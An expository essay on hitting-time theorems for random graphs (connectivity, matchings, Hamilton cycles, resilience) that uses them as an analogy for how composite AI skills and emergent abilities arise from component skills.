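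They conjectured that a factor has the same threshold as two conditions combined: every vertex is covered, and enough vertices can fill each role. They thought even a hitting-time version might be true. Gerke and McDowell (2013), in *Non-Vertex-Balanced Factors in Random Graphs*, proved the threshold conjecture for every small graph that has a vertex outside all its densest parts, such as the tail here. According to Böttcher, the case still open in 2017 was graphs whose densest parts together include every vertex but which have a smaller part as dense as the whole.

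Gerke and McDowell also consider a triangle together with a separate single vertex. A factor then consists of $n/4$ disjoint triangles and $n/4$ spare vertices. Any vertex can be spare, so a factor can exist even when a few vertices lie in no triangle, and an edge probability of order $n^{-2/3}$ is enough. If we decide in advance which vertices must be in triangles, no factor exists when even one of them lies in no triangle, so the required probability rises by a factor of order $(\ln n)^{1/3}$.

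### Tight Hamilton cycles

A tight Hamilton cycle of triples arranges all the vertices in a ring so that every three consecutive vertices form a triple. For example, the triples ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF, EFA and FAB form a tight Hamilton cycle on six vertices. Neighbouring triples share two vertices, but in a loose Hamilton cycle they share only one.

The last isolated vertex disappears after about $\tfrac13 n\ln n$ random triples, or 2,300 for $n = 1{,}000$ vertices. At that point only about 48 pairs of triples share two vertices, but a tight Hamilton cycle needs 1,000 such pairs. The cycle typically appears only after about 452,000 triples, when each possible triple is present with probability about $e/n$.

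This threshold comes from counting possible cycles. There are $(n-1)!/2$ ways to arrange the vertices in a ring, and each arrangement needs $n$ particular triples. If each triple is present with probability $p$, the expected number of tight Hamilton cycles is

$$\frac{(n-1)!}{2}p^n\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}\left(\frac{np}{e}\right)^n.$$

For 1,000 vertices, the expected number of cycles is about $10^{-47}$ when $p$ is 10% below $e/n$ and about $10^{40}$ when it is 10% above. The probability that a cycle exists can't exceed the expected number, so below $e/n$ there is almost never one. Yet at $0.9e/n$ the average vertex is in more than 1,200 triples, so no vertex has too few.

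A large expected number of cycles does not guarantee that one exists, so the upper bound on the threshold needs a further argument. Dudek and Frieze (2011), in *Tight Hamilton Cycles in Random Uniform Hypergraphs*, showed that the threshold for triples is of order $1/n$, and that $e/n$ is the sharp threshold when each edge has four or more vertices. Narayanan and Schacht (2019), in *Sharp thresholds for nonlinear Hamiltonian cycles in hypergraphs*, proved that $e/n$ is also sharp for triples. They combined Ehud Friedgut's general theorem on sharp thresholds with an estimate of how much the number of cycles varies. According to *Exact threshold and limiting distribution for non-linear Hamilton cycles* (2024), a cycle appears as soon as the expected number tends to infinity, however slowly.

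This makes the transition very abrupt. On 1,000 vertices, adding about 4,200 triples, less than 1% of the total, raises the expected number of cycles from 0.01 to 100. So a global property can appear abruptly even when no local obstacle was preventing it.

For loose Hamilton cycles, the two obstacles disappear in the opposite order. The expected number of cycles is already very large while some vertices are still isolated, so the hitting time is the moment the last isolated vertex gains an edge. *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures* (2023) discusses both kinds of obstacle and a conjecture of Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai that nothing else affects the threshold for a given graph. More precisely, they conjecture that the true threshold is at most a constant times $\ln n$ times the smallest $p$ at which the expected number of copies of the graph, and of each of its parts, is at least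 1. The conjecture was still open in 2023, although a more abstract version had been proved.

### Dense host graphs

For Hamilton cycles, a high minimum degree in the host is enough to restore the hitting-time theorem. Tony Johansson (not the Johansson of the factor theorem) proved that if every vertex of the host has at least $(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)n$ edges, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, then with high probability the Hamilton cycle appears when the random subgraph's minimum degree reaches 2. Alon and Krivelevich extended the result to any fixed number of edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles in *Hitting time of edge disjoint Hamilton cycles in random subgraph processes* (2021).

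This condition rules out a bottleneck like the one between the two cliques. Suppose a host on 1,000 vertices has 510 edges at every vertex. In any set of 500 vertices, each vertex has at most 499 neighbours inside the set, so it has at least 11 outside. That means at least 5,500 host edges leave the set, and about 75 of them have typically arrived by the time the last isolated vertex disappears.

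The proof still uses rotations, but the single edge that would close a path into a cycle may not be in the host. Alon and Krivelevich instead use pairs of edges, an idea of Richard Montgomery. Suppose a path through every vertex has ends $x$ and $y$, and $u$ and $v$ are consecutive vertices on it, with $u$ nearer to $x$. If we add the edges $xv$ and $yu$ and remove $uv$, we get a Hamilton cycle. Since $x$ and $y$ are each adjacent in the host to more than half of all vertices, both added edges are in the host for at least about $2\varepsilon n$ choices of $uv$.

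A minimum degree above $n/2$ is sufficient but not necessary. Alon and Krivelevich prove the same result when the minimum degree is at least $(2\alpha+\beta)n$ and every two disjoint sets $U$ and $W$, each with at least $\alpha n$ vertices, have at least $\beta|U||W|$ host edges between them. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, for example, a minimum degree of $0.15n$ is enough.

### Bipartite host graphs

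In a bipartite host with $n$ vertices on each side, each vertex has at most $n$ edges, half the total number of vertices. Bollobás and Yoshiharu Kohayakawa proved the hitting-time theorem for Hamilton cycles when the host has every edge between the sides. Wang (2026), in *On the hitting time of Hamiltonicity in bipartite Dirac graphs*, showed that the theorem still holds when the host has minimum degree at least $(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)n$. Two large sets on the same side have no edges between them, so the usual way of extending a path can fail. Wang instead uses collections of cycles and at most one path, gradually merging them into a single cycle.

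A theorem of John Moon and Leo Moser guarantees that the host has a Hamilton cycle if its minimum degree is at least $(n+1)/2$. Wang points out that this condition is not enough for the hitting-time theorem. An example with 101 vertices on each side shows why. One side consists of a set $A$ of 51 vertices and a set $A'$ of 50, and the other consists of a set $B$ of 51 and a set $B'$ of 50. The host has every edge between the two sides, except that between $A$ and $B$ it has only the edges that touch one chosen vertex of $A$ or one chosen vertex of $B$. Every vertex then has at least 51 edges, as Moon and Moser's theorem requires.

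A Hamilton cycle has 102 edges at the vertices of $A$. At most four can lead to $B$, because each must use one of the two chosen vertices, so at least 98 lead to $B'$. The 50 vertices of $B'$ have only 100 cycle edges. If three of them have at most one edge to $A$ each, at most 97 cycle edges can run between $A$ and $B'$, so there is no Hamilton cycle. These three vertices may have many edges to $A'$, so they don't look like local obstacles. When the minimum degree reaches 2, a large host built this way has at least three such vertices in at least one run in 27, by a rough estimate.

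### Sparse host graphs

Host graphs can also be much sparser, provided their edges are well spread out. An $(n,d,\lambda)$-graph has $n$ vertices with $d$ edges each, and all eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix except the largest have absolute value at most $\lambda$. A random graph of the same density has on average about $d|U||W|/n$ edges between two disjoint vertex sets $U$ and $W$. In an $(n,d,\lambda)$-graph, the number of edges between them differs from $d|U||W|/n$ by at most $\lambda\sqrt{|U||W|}$. If $\lambda$ is small compared with $d$, two large disjoint sets therefore cannot have far fewer edges between them than this average.

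Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hitting time for Hamilton cycles in pseudorandom graphs* that there is a constant $C$ such that the Hamilton-cycle theorem holds for every host of this kind with $d/\lambda\ge C$. Earlier results needed $d$ to grow at least as fast as a power of $n$, but here it can be a large constant. In very sparse hosts, the process has to add a substantial share of the edges before the minimum degree reaches 2. In a host with a million vertices and 20 edges at each vertex, for example, that share is typically about 58%, compared with 0.0016% in the complete graph on the same number of vertices.

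A recent theorem guarantees a Hamilton cycle in any graph that expands strongly enough, but Chen and colleagues could not apply it directly. When the minimum degree reaches 2, some vertex has only two neighbours, so the graph cannot expand by more than a factor of two. They therefore delete the low-degree vertices and join two neighbours of each by an artificial edge. They show that the resulting graph has a Hamilton cycle through all the artificial edges, then replace each of those edges with a path through the corresponding deleted vertex. This works because the low-degree vertices are few and more than four edges apart.

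The hypercube is another sparse host for which the theorems hold. Its vertices are the strings of $d$ zeros and ones, and an edge joins any two that differ in one digit. The 20-dimensional hypercube has about a million vertices and 10.5 million edges. If we include each edge with probability $\tfrac12$, the expected number of isolated vertices is $2^{20}\cdot2^{-20}=1$, so the last isolated vertex typically disappears when about half the edges have arrived. Bollobás proved that, with high probability, a perfect matching appears at the same step. Condon, Espuny Díaz, Girão, Kühn and Osthus proved the corresponding theorem for any fixed number of edge-disjoint Hamilton cycles.

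The hypercube has $\lambda=d$, so it is not strongly pseudorandom in the sense of Chen and colleagues, but it has no narrow bottleneck. In 20 dimensions, for example, 524,288 edges connect the strings that start with 0 to those that start with 1, and about half of these edges have typically arrived when the last isolated vertex disappears.

### Hosts drawn from a graphon

Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues proved a theorem for random host graphs in which some vertices are far better connected than others. We build the host from a graphon, a symmetric function $W(x,y)$ with values between 0 and 1. We give each vertex a random type between 0 and 1, and include an edge between vertices of types $x$ and $y$ with probability $W(x,y)$. The process then adds the host's edges in random order.

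By the theorem, with high probability, the graph becomes connected when the last isolated vertex disappears, provided the graphon meets two conditions. First, however the types are split into two groups of positive share, there must be some chance of an edge between the groups. Second, poorly connected types must be rare. If $g(t)$ is the share of types whose average connection probability is at most $t$, then $g(t)/t$ must tend to 0 as $t$ tends to 0.

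Without the first condition, the host could be two separate graphs. Every vertex would eventually gain an edge, but the graph would never become connected. Without the second, the host itself may have isolated vertices. Take $W(x,y)=xy$, for which type $x$ has average connection probability $x/2$ and $g(t)=2t$. With 1,000 vertices this host has about 125,000 edges, but the expected number of isolated vertices is

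$$n\int_0^1\left(1-\frac x2\right)^{n-1}dx=2(1-2^{-n}),$$

which is almost exactly 2 however large $n$ is. For large $n$, about 86% of these hosts have an isolated vertex, so neither hitting time is ever reached.

Changing the graphon to $W(x,y)=\sqrt{xy}$ makes low types better connected. Now $g(t)=\tfrac94t^2$ for small $t$, so both conditions hold and the two hitting times coincide with high probability. But their shared value varies widely from run to run. On 1,000 vertices, the probability of connectivity is about 10% at 10,000 edges and reaches 90% only at about 46,000. So a hitting-time theorem can hold without a sharp threshold. If every type has average connection probability above some fixed positive number, the hitting time is again close to a constant multiple of $n\ln n$.

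### What the successful cases have in common

The proofs and counterexamples suggest four conditions, which could also be checked for a composite AI skill. The list is an interpretation of the proofs, not a theorem.

1. The local obstacle rules out the global property in every run. A vertex in no triangle blocks a triangle factor, but it does no harm if the structure can leave that vertex out.

2. Away from the last local obstacles, there are many interchangeable ways to complete the structure. The proofs for Hamilton cycles use a large supply of edges, or pairs of edges, that would lengthen a path. Below $e/n$, there are too few possible routes for a tight Hamilton cycle, even though every vertex is in many triples.

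3. No bottleneck divides the graph. Alon and Krivelevich's proof for hosts of high minimum degree shows that, at the hitting time, every set containing between a third and slightly more than half of the vertices has more than $n\sqrt{\ln n}$ edges leaving it. That is 3.7 million edges when $n$ is a million.

4. The last local obstacles are far apart, so that fixing one doesn't interfere with fixing another. Suppose the host is a large clique plus two extra vertices, each with edges only to the same two clique vertices. When the second extra vertex gains its first edge, there is a one-in-three chance that both extra vertices depend on the same neighbour. The perfect matching then has to wait for another edge, however large the clique is.

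The conditions are stated too loosely to guarantee a hitting-time theorem, since words like "many" and "far apart" mean different things in different proofs. Some of the conditions are also not necessary. For example, two cliques of even size joined by a single edge have an extreme bottleneck, but a perfect matching still usually appears as soon as the last isolated vertex gains an edge.

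## Calculations: how much of the property exists before the last step

The hitting-time theorem shows that two events coincide, but it doesn't show that the graph changes much when they do. In a graph with a million vertices, the edge that attaches the last isolated vertex typically enlarges the largest component by only 0.0001%. By most graded measures, the structure is almost complete millions of edges earlier.

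### The largest component

Suppose a fraction $a$ of the first $\tfrac12n\ln n$ edges have arrived. The average degree is then $c=a\ln n$, so a vertex is isolated with probability about $e^{-c}=n^{-a}$, and the expected number of isolated vertices is about $n^{1-a}$. If the largest component contains a share $s$ of the vertices, then

$$1-s=e^{-cs},$$

because a vertex lies outside this component when none of its edges lead into it. The table applies these formulas to a million vertices. The last column gives the share of vertices on the longest cycle, a graded measure for Hamilton cycles.

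| Share of $\tfrac12n\ln n$ | Edges | Expected isolated vertices | Vertices in the largest component | Vertices on the longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.73 million | 31,623 | 96.4% | under 85% |
| 50% | 3.45 million | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 75% | 5.18 million | 32 | 99.997% | 99.96% |
| 90% | 6.22 million | 4 | 99.9996% | 99.995% |
| 100% | 6.91 million | 1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

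In a graph on a million vertices with half the threshold number of edges, about 1,000 isolated vertices and three or four pairs lie outside the largest component. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) shows that by two thirds of the threshold, with high probability, only isolated vertices remain outside it. About 100 vertices are then left to attach.

The last step matters more in small graphs. On 100 vertices, the largest component has only about 86% of the vertices at the halfway point, and the final edge typically adds 1%. On six vertices, the final edge adds at least a sixth. An AI skill with only a few parts might therefore improve noticeably when the last one arrives, even on a graded measure.

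### The longest cycle and the missing edges

Anastos and Frieze (2019), in *A scaling limit for the length of the longest cycle*, studied random graphs with a large fixed average degree $c$. They showed that the share of vertices missing from the longest cycle is about

$$(c+1)e^{-c}+c^2e^{-2c}.$$

The first term is the share of vertices that have fewer than two edges and so cannot be on a cycle. The second is mostly the share of vertices with two edges, one of which leads to a dead end. For a graph with a million vertices and 3.45 million edges, the formula gives about 7,960 missing vertices, and all but about 50 of them have fewer than two edges.

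We can also count the fewest edges we would have to add to create a Hamilton cycle if we chose them ourselves. This number equals the smallest number of separate paths that cover every vertex, because joining $k$ paths end to end in a ring takes $k$ edges. A vertex with one edge must be the end of a path, and an isolated vertex must be a path on its own. At the halfway point there are about 6,900 vertices with one edge and 1,000 isolated vertices, so we need at least about 6,900/2 + 1,000 = 4,450 edges. *Hamilton completion and the path cover number of sparse random graphs* (Alon and Krivelevich, 2022) proves that this lower bound is close to the true number when the average degree is large.

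So about 4,500 well-chosen edges should be enough to complete a Hamilton cycle, but the random process typically needs another 4.8 million. The graph has 42% of the edges it will have when the cycle appears. Whether it is close to having one depends on whether we measure the missing structure or the time the process will take to add it.

### The wait for the last vertex

When $j$ isolated vertices remain, about $jn$ of the roughly $n^2/2$ missing edges would attach one of them. The next edge therefore attaches one with probability about $2j/n$, and the average wait is about $n/(2j)$ edges. For the last vertex, the average wait is $n/2$ edges, which is 500,000 in a graph with a million vertices. The two vertices before it take about 250,000 and 167,000 edges. Attaching the last three vertices therefore takes about 13% of the edges in an average run, and attaching the last thousand takes about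 half.

The wait for the last vertex also makes the hitting time hard to predict, because it accounts for about 61% of the variance. By the window formula of Erdős and Rényi, the hitting time has mean about $\tfrac12n(\ln n+0.577)$ and standard deviation about $0.64n$. On a million vertices, the mean is 7.2 million edges, and in 90% of runs the graph becomes connected between about 6.4 and 8.4 million.

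The standard deviation is of order $n$ and the mean is of order $n\ln n$, so their ratio shrinks only like $1/\ln n$. The ratio is 17% on 1,000 vertices, 9% on a million and 6% on a billion. Reducing it to 1% would take around $10^{55}$ vertices.

### A measure that does jump

The number of Hamilton cycles changes enormously at the last step. Glebov and Krivelevich (2012), in *On the number of Hamilton cycles in sparse random graphs*, worked out how many appear when the last vertex gains its second edge. With high probability, the count jumps from zero to

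$$\left(\frac{(1+o(1))\ln n}{e}\right)^n.$$

Ignoring the $o(1)$ term, this is about $10^{706{,}000}$ on a million vertices. León and Liu give a sharper estimate that uses the actual hitting time $\tau$:

$$\left(\frac{2\tau}{en}\right)^n\exp\left(O\left(\frac n{\ln n}\right)\right).$$

Its main factor is about $10^{782{,}000}$ at a typical hitting time of 8.2 million edges. The large difference between the two figures shows how much the error terms still matter at this size.

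These Hamilton cycles all use the last edge, because the graph had none before it was added. Removing that edge from a cycle leaves a path through all the vertices, and that path already existed. The number of spanning trees jumps from zero in the same way when the graph becomes connected. Each new tree consists of the edge that joins the last two pieces and a spanning tree of each piece, both of which already existed.

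A count of complete structures is therefore a poor measure of progress, because it stays at zero until the first one appears, however close the graph is to having one. A score that counts only fully correct answers can hide progress on an AI benchmark for the same reason.

### How often the coincidence fails

We can use the most common remaining obstacle to estimate how often the hitting times differ. For connectivity, this obstacle is a pair of vertices joined only to each other, and the earlier calculations give an estimated failure rate of $(\ln n)/n$. For perfect matchings, it is a cherry (two degree-one vertices with the same neighbor), and the estimated rate is $(\ln n)^2/n$.

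For Hamilton cycles, the most common obstacle is three vertices of degree 2 with a shared neighbour. At $p=(\ln n+\ln\ln n+c)/n$, their expected number is about

$$n\binom n3p^3\left(np\,e^{-np}\right)^3\approx\frac{(\ln n)^3}{6n^2}e^{-3c}.$$

The factors give the number of ways to choose the vertices, the probability of the three edges to the shared neighbour, and the probability that each of the three vertices has exactly one other edge. The average of $e^{-3c}$ over the time when the minimum degree reaches 2 is 6, so the estimated failure rate is $(\ln n)^3/n^2$.

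| Vertices | Connectivity (estimate) | Perfect matching (estimate) | Hamilton cycle (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 380 million |

These are leading-order estimates, and they are least reliable for 100 vertices, where the neglected terms are not much smaller than the main one.

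We can check the estimates for Hamilton cycles against a simulation by Vandegriend and Culberson (2011) in *The Gn,m Phase Transition is Not Hard for the Hamiltonian Cycle Problem*. They generated 10,000 graphs of each size by adding random edges until every vertex had at least two, then searched each graph for a Hamilton cycle.

| Vertices | Graphs without a Hamilton cycle, out of 10,000 | Number predicted by $(\ln n)^3/n^2$ |
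|---|---|---|
| 100 | 154 | 98 |
| 200 | 56 | 37 |
| 300 | 29 | 21 |
| 400 | 20 | 13 |
| 500 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 |

On graphs with up to 500 vertices, failures are about one and a half times as common as predicted, but they become rarer at about the predicted rate. With only three failures on 1,000 vertices, we can't tell whether the formula becomes more accurate as graphs grow. Even so, the simulation shows that the theorem is a good guide for graphs with only a few hundred vertices.

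Most of the failures also had simple causes. Before searching, the program deleted edges that no Hamilton cycle could use, then checked the degrees and looked for a single vertex whose removal would disconnect the graph. These checks caught 276 of the 277 failures. The remaining graph, on 100 vertices, was still unsolved after a search of more than 26 million steps. A search from a different starting point proved in three steps that it had no Hamilton cycle, because the obstacle was confined to a small part of the graph.

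### How much damage the structure can withstand

We can also measure how much of a structure exists by how many edges we can remove without destroying it. A property is $\alpha$-resilient if it survives no matter which edges we delete, as long as we delete at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the edges at each vertex.

Nenadov, Steger and Trujić (2017), in *Resilience of Perfect Matchings and Hamiltonicity in Random Graph Processes*, applied this test to the 2-core, which is what remains after repeatedly removing vertices with fewer than two edges. For any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, with high probability, from $\tfrac{1+\varepsilon}{6}n\ln n$ edges onwards, the 2-core keeps a Hamilton cycle even when the adversary deletes up to a fraction $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ of the edges at each vertex. For very large $n$ and small $\varepsilon$, that edge count is about a third of the number present when the whole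 graph gets its first Hamilton cycle.

Łuczak had already shown that, when there is no adversary, the 2-core has a Hamilton cycle from about this point. Before then, the 2-core typically contains three vertices of degree 2 with a shared neighbour. The expected number of such triples is about $nc^6e^{-3c}/6$ at average degree $c$, which becomes small only when $c$ exceeds $\tfrac13\ln n$ by enough to cancel the factor $c^6$.

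That factor makes a large difference at ordinary sizes. On a million vertices, $\tfrac16n\ln n$ is 2.3 million edges, but a graph with that many edges still has roughly 1,600 of these triples. Their expected number falls to one only at about 4.1 million edges, which is half, rather than a third, of the 8.2 million typically needed for a Hamilton cycle. At 4.1 million edges, the 2-core contains about 99.8% of the vertices.

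There are similar results for the other two properties. Haller and Trujić (2018), in *On resilience of connectivity in the evolution of random graphs*, proved that the largest component stays connected under the same kind of attack, again from about $\tfrac16n\ln n$ edges. Earlier, there are typically two vertices of degree 1 attached to the same vertex of degree 3. The adversary can delete that vertex's third edge and cut off all three. For perfect matchings, Nenadov and colleagues remove the isolated vertices and need about $\tfrac14n\ln n$ edges, because cherries last until then. (If the number of remaining vertices is odd, the matching may leave one out.)

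The last local obstacle to a Hamilton cycle disappears at the step when the minimum degree reaches 2. With high probability, the graph is already resilient at that step, in that a Hamilton cycle remains even if an adversary deletes nearly half the edges at each vertex. Montgomery (2017), in *Hamiltonicity in random graphs is born resilient*, and Nenadov and colleagues proved this independently.

One half is the best possible fraction. In any graph, we can split the vertices into two groups so that every vertex has at least half its edges to the other group. An adversary allowed to delete slightly more than half the edges at each vertex can therefore remove all the edges inside the groups. If the groups have different sizes, no Hamilton cycle remains, because it would have to alternate between them. If they have the same size, the adversary can first make the sizes unequal by moving a vertex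 whose edges divide almost equally between the groups.

This resilience depends on the limit on deletions at each vertex. If a vertex has only two edges, the adversary can't delete either, because even one deletion would exceed the limit. Without the limit, deleting either edge would destroy every Hamilton cycle. Random deletion is also much more harmful than the permitted attack. If we delete half the edges at random when a Hamilton cycle first appears on a million vertices, about 270 vertices typically become isolated. The graph is robust where vertices have many edges, but fragile at the vertices that were last to gain the edges they needed.

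## Mathematical models of a composite AI skill and its weakest component

The table completes the analogy between the random graph process and an AI system.

| Random graph process | AI system |
|---|---|
| A vertex | A component skill |
| A vertex still missing its first edge | A component skill that the system lacks |
| Adding an edge | A step of training |
| A connected graph | The composite skill |
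| The share of vertices in the largest component | A graded score on the composite task |

Suppose an AI agent repairs software by finding the fault, writing a fix and testing it. Each of these skills would be a vertex, and the ability to repair software would correspond to the graph being connected.

The analogy fits edges poorly. An edge joins two vertices, so a vertex that stops being isolated is immediately connected to another vertex. But an AI system might learn to write tests without learning to use them when it repairs a fault. We could instead treat an edge as the ability to combine two skills. Some models of language learning do this and lead to a different conclusion about the last component.

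The last-component claim has three parts:

- Necessity: the system cannot have the composite skill while it lacks any component.
- Sufficiency: the system has the composite skill as soon as it has every component.
- Abruptness: the composite skill appears suddenly when the last component arrives.

A graph with an isolated vertex cannot be connected, and the hitting-time theorem proves that a large random graph, built by adding edges one at a time, becomes connected with high probability as soon as its last isolated vertex gains an edge. Whether the change is abrupt depends on the measure. In AI, it is open to question whether a composite skill needs every component, whether gaining the last missing component is enough to produce it, and whether it appears abruptly.

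### Necessity and sufficiency

A network can sometimes learn a composite skill without first learning one of its supposed components. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained networks on strings of random bits. The answer to a parent task is the parity of certain bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd. The answer to a child task combines the parent's answer with the parity of some other bits. When child examples were only slightly more common than parent examples, the networks learned the parent tasks first. When child examples were five times as common, the networks learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by computing the answer more directly. So whether a skill is a necessary component can depend on the training data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also reports some composite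 skills that appear before one of their supposed components.

A system can also have every component skill and still lack the composite skill. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) studied small networks that learned facts about three relations. Following the first relation and then the second always leads to the same place as following the third, just as walking one block east and then one block north leads to the diagonally opposite corner. The facts about the third relation involved different objects from the facts about the first two, so the data did not determine how the relations fitted together.

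Rydel then added a single fact that linked them. After 2,000 more passes through the data, one-layer networks answered 77% of new questions about the third relation correctly, and networks with two or three layers answered 100% correctly. Without the extra fact, the networks answered between 3% and 11% correctly. The median one-layer network took 1,850 passes to reach 90% accuracy, while the median three-layer network took 60.

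The missing fact is more like the single edge between two cliques than like an isolated vertex. The likeness is even closer in another of Rydel's experiments, where the networks learned two separate maps and one fact joining them fixed their relative position.

Large language models can have a similar problem with skills demonstrated in a prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that examples of the simple tasks could make models worse at the composite task, because the models had trouble recognizing and combining the right skills.

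Two other conditions from the graph proofs may fail. An AI task may have only one workable method instead of many interchangeable ones, and two missing skills might compete for the same limited resource, such as memory.

### What the analogy leaves out

The random graph process adds edges at random, so the last isolated vertex typically takes a long time to get an edge. AI developers can notice a missing skill and collect training data for it, so the last component skill might arrive much sooner. It might also take longer if developers have already trained all the easy skills.

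The theorems are about the limit as $n$ grows, but a composite skill may have only a few components. With four vertices, the graph is still disconnected when its last isolated vertex disappears in exactly one run in five, because that is how often the second edge shares no vertex with the first.

The proofs also depend on knowing every obstacle. Tutte's condition covers them all for perfect matchings, but nobody has a complete list of the reasons an AI agent might fail to repair software, so we can't prove that a missing component is the most likely reason.

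Without a theorem, we can still work out what follows from explicit assumptions about how component scores combine.

### The weakest-link model

Suppose that success on the composite task equals the lowest component score:

$$C=\min(p_1,\ldots,p_n).$$

If the agent scores 0.9 at finding faults, 0.8 at writing fixes and 0.3 at testing them, its composite score is 0.3, the lowest of the three. Better fault-finding would not change the composite. Raising the testing score to 0.95 would lift the composite only to 0.8, because writing fixes would then be the weakest component.

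If the scores are probabilities of success, this model is exact when the failures are nested, meaning that whenever a component fails on a case, every weaker component fails on it too.

### The product model

If the components fail independently, and the task needs all of them, the probability of success is the product

$$C=p_1p_2\cdots p_n.$$

The table compares the two models for ten components.

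| Component scores | Weakest-link model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.95, one at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Nine at 0.95, one at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| All ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| All ten at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the first two rows, only the tenth component improves. Each 0.1 it gains adds 0.063 to the product, so the composite rises linearly but more slowly than the component, and it improves gradually if the component does.

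In the last three rows, the components improve together, so the product rises $10p^9$ times as fast as each component, or 6.3 times as fast when $p=0.95$. The curve is steep even though there is no last component.

Real failures are unlikely to be either perfectly nested or fully independent. Whatever the dependence, the probability that every component succeeds is at most the lowest $p_i$ and at least $1-\sum(1-p_i)$, or 0 if that is negative. For ten components at 0.95, this probability is between 0.5 and 0.95, and the product model gives 0.60. Component scores alone can therefore be consistent with a wide range of composite scores.

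### The last-arrival model

Now suppose that component $i$ arrives at time $T_i$ and the system never loses it. If the components are necessary and together sufficient, the composite arrives at

$$T=\max(T_1,\ldots,T_n).$$

This is the closest counterpart of a hitting-time theorem, but the composite improves only as abruptly as its last component. If that component takes 1,000 training steps to go from 10% to 90% reliable, and the others are already reliable, the composite also takes about 1,000 steps.

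Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, analysed a random version of this model. Each of $n$ components has probability $p$ of arriving at each step, independently of the others. The probability that all of them have arrived by step $t$ is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p=0.01$, a single component has an even chance of arriving by step 69, while ten components have an even chance of all arriving by step 269. The probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 219 steps for one component and 296 steps for all ten. The rise for ten is therefore more gradual in steps, though it is sharper relative to the time already passed.

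If $p$ is small and we set $t=(\ln n+c)/p$, the probability tends to $e^{-e^{-c}}$ as $n$ grows. This is also the limiting probability that a random graph with edge probability $(\ln n+c)/n$ is connected, where isolated vertices correspond to components that have not arrived.

However, the curve describes the chance of success over many runs. In any one run, the composite switches on in a single step because the model assumes that each component does, so the model cannot explain the abruptness.

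Okawa and colleagues also trained an image generator on simple shapes and asked it for a small blue triangle, a combination missing from its training data. The generator learned rough shapes and sizes within a few passes through the data, but it got the triangle's colour right only after about 40 passes. A score that multiplied the probabilities of the correct shape, size and colour rose suddenly at the end, while a score that added them rose smoothly.

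### All-or-nothing scores

The product model is also central to the dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps came from how researchers scored answers. If an answer has $L$ tokens (units of text), and a model gets each one right independently with probability $q$, the whole answer is right with probability $q^L$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-q)$, which changes much more gradually.

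As an illustration, they assume that the model's loss per token falls as a power of its number of parameters $N$, which gives

$$q=e^{-(c/N)^a}.$$

The table uses $a=0.5$ and sets $q=0.5$ at one billion parameters.

| Parameters | One token correct | All five tokens correct | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 10 billion | 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 100 billion | 93% | 71% | 0.3 |

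About half the time, the smallest model would get no answer fully right on a 20-question test, so it could appear to lack the ability. With larger arithmetic test sets, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

In this example, requiring five tokens instead of one shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic scale of model size, without making it steeper. A model needs 25 times as many parameters for the same score, so more of the models researchers test fall on the flat part near zero.

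Schaeffer and colleagues also examined reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under one of two measures, exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability. For one family of models, jumps under the multiple-choice score disappeared when the researchers used the models' probabilities instead. They concluded that the scoring produced some of the reported jumps, not that sudden abilities are impossible.

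Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* replied that an all-or-nothing score is often the right one. An athlete's jumping height may improve gradually, but becoming able to clear a one-metre hurdle is still a real change. Many reasoning tasks also require every step to succeed, and we may not know the steps until someone has solved the task. A smooth measure might therefore exist but not help predict the sudden improvement.

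Two other replies questioned whether smooth measures always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, even under continuous scores, performance on two exam benchmarks began to improve only when a model's training loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) described a retrieval task that a network with fewer than a certain number of layers cannot solve under any scoring method. The missing component is part of the architecture, so more training can't supply it.

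Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends that, before treating a jump as a new ability, researchers try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts and look for internal changes that precede the jump. The strongest evidence would be a mechanism whose removal destroys the ability and whose restoration brings it back.

### Competence at combinations of skills

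*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses random graphs to argue that composite skills improve gradually. The graph has skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. Each text has edges to $k$ randomly chosen skills, and a reader needs all of them to understand it. A model's competence at a skill is the fraction of questions it answers correctly about texts that use that skill, so competence is a matter of degree rather than something the model either has or lacks.

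Their main result is that if a larger model's loss is $k'$ times smaller than a smaller model's, not counting the unpredictability of language itself, the theory guarantees that it is as competent at combinations of $k'$ skills as the smaller model is at single skills. The proof joins texts in groups of $k'$. If the larger model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, it makes a mistake on at most 10% of pairs, so it does as well on pairs as a smaller model that makes mistakes on 10% of single texts.

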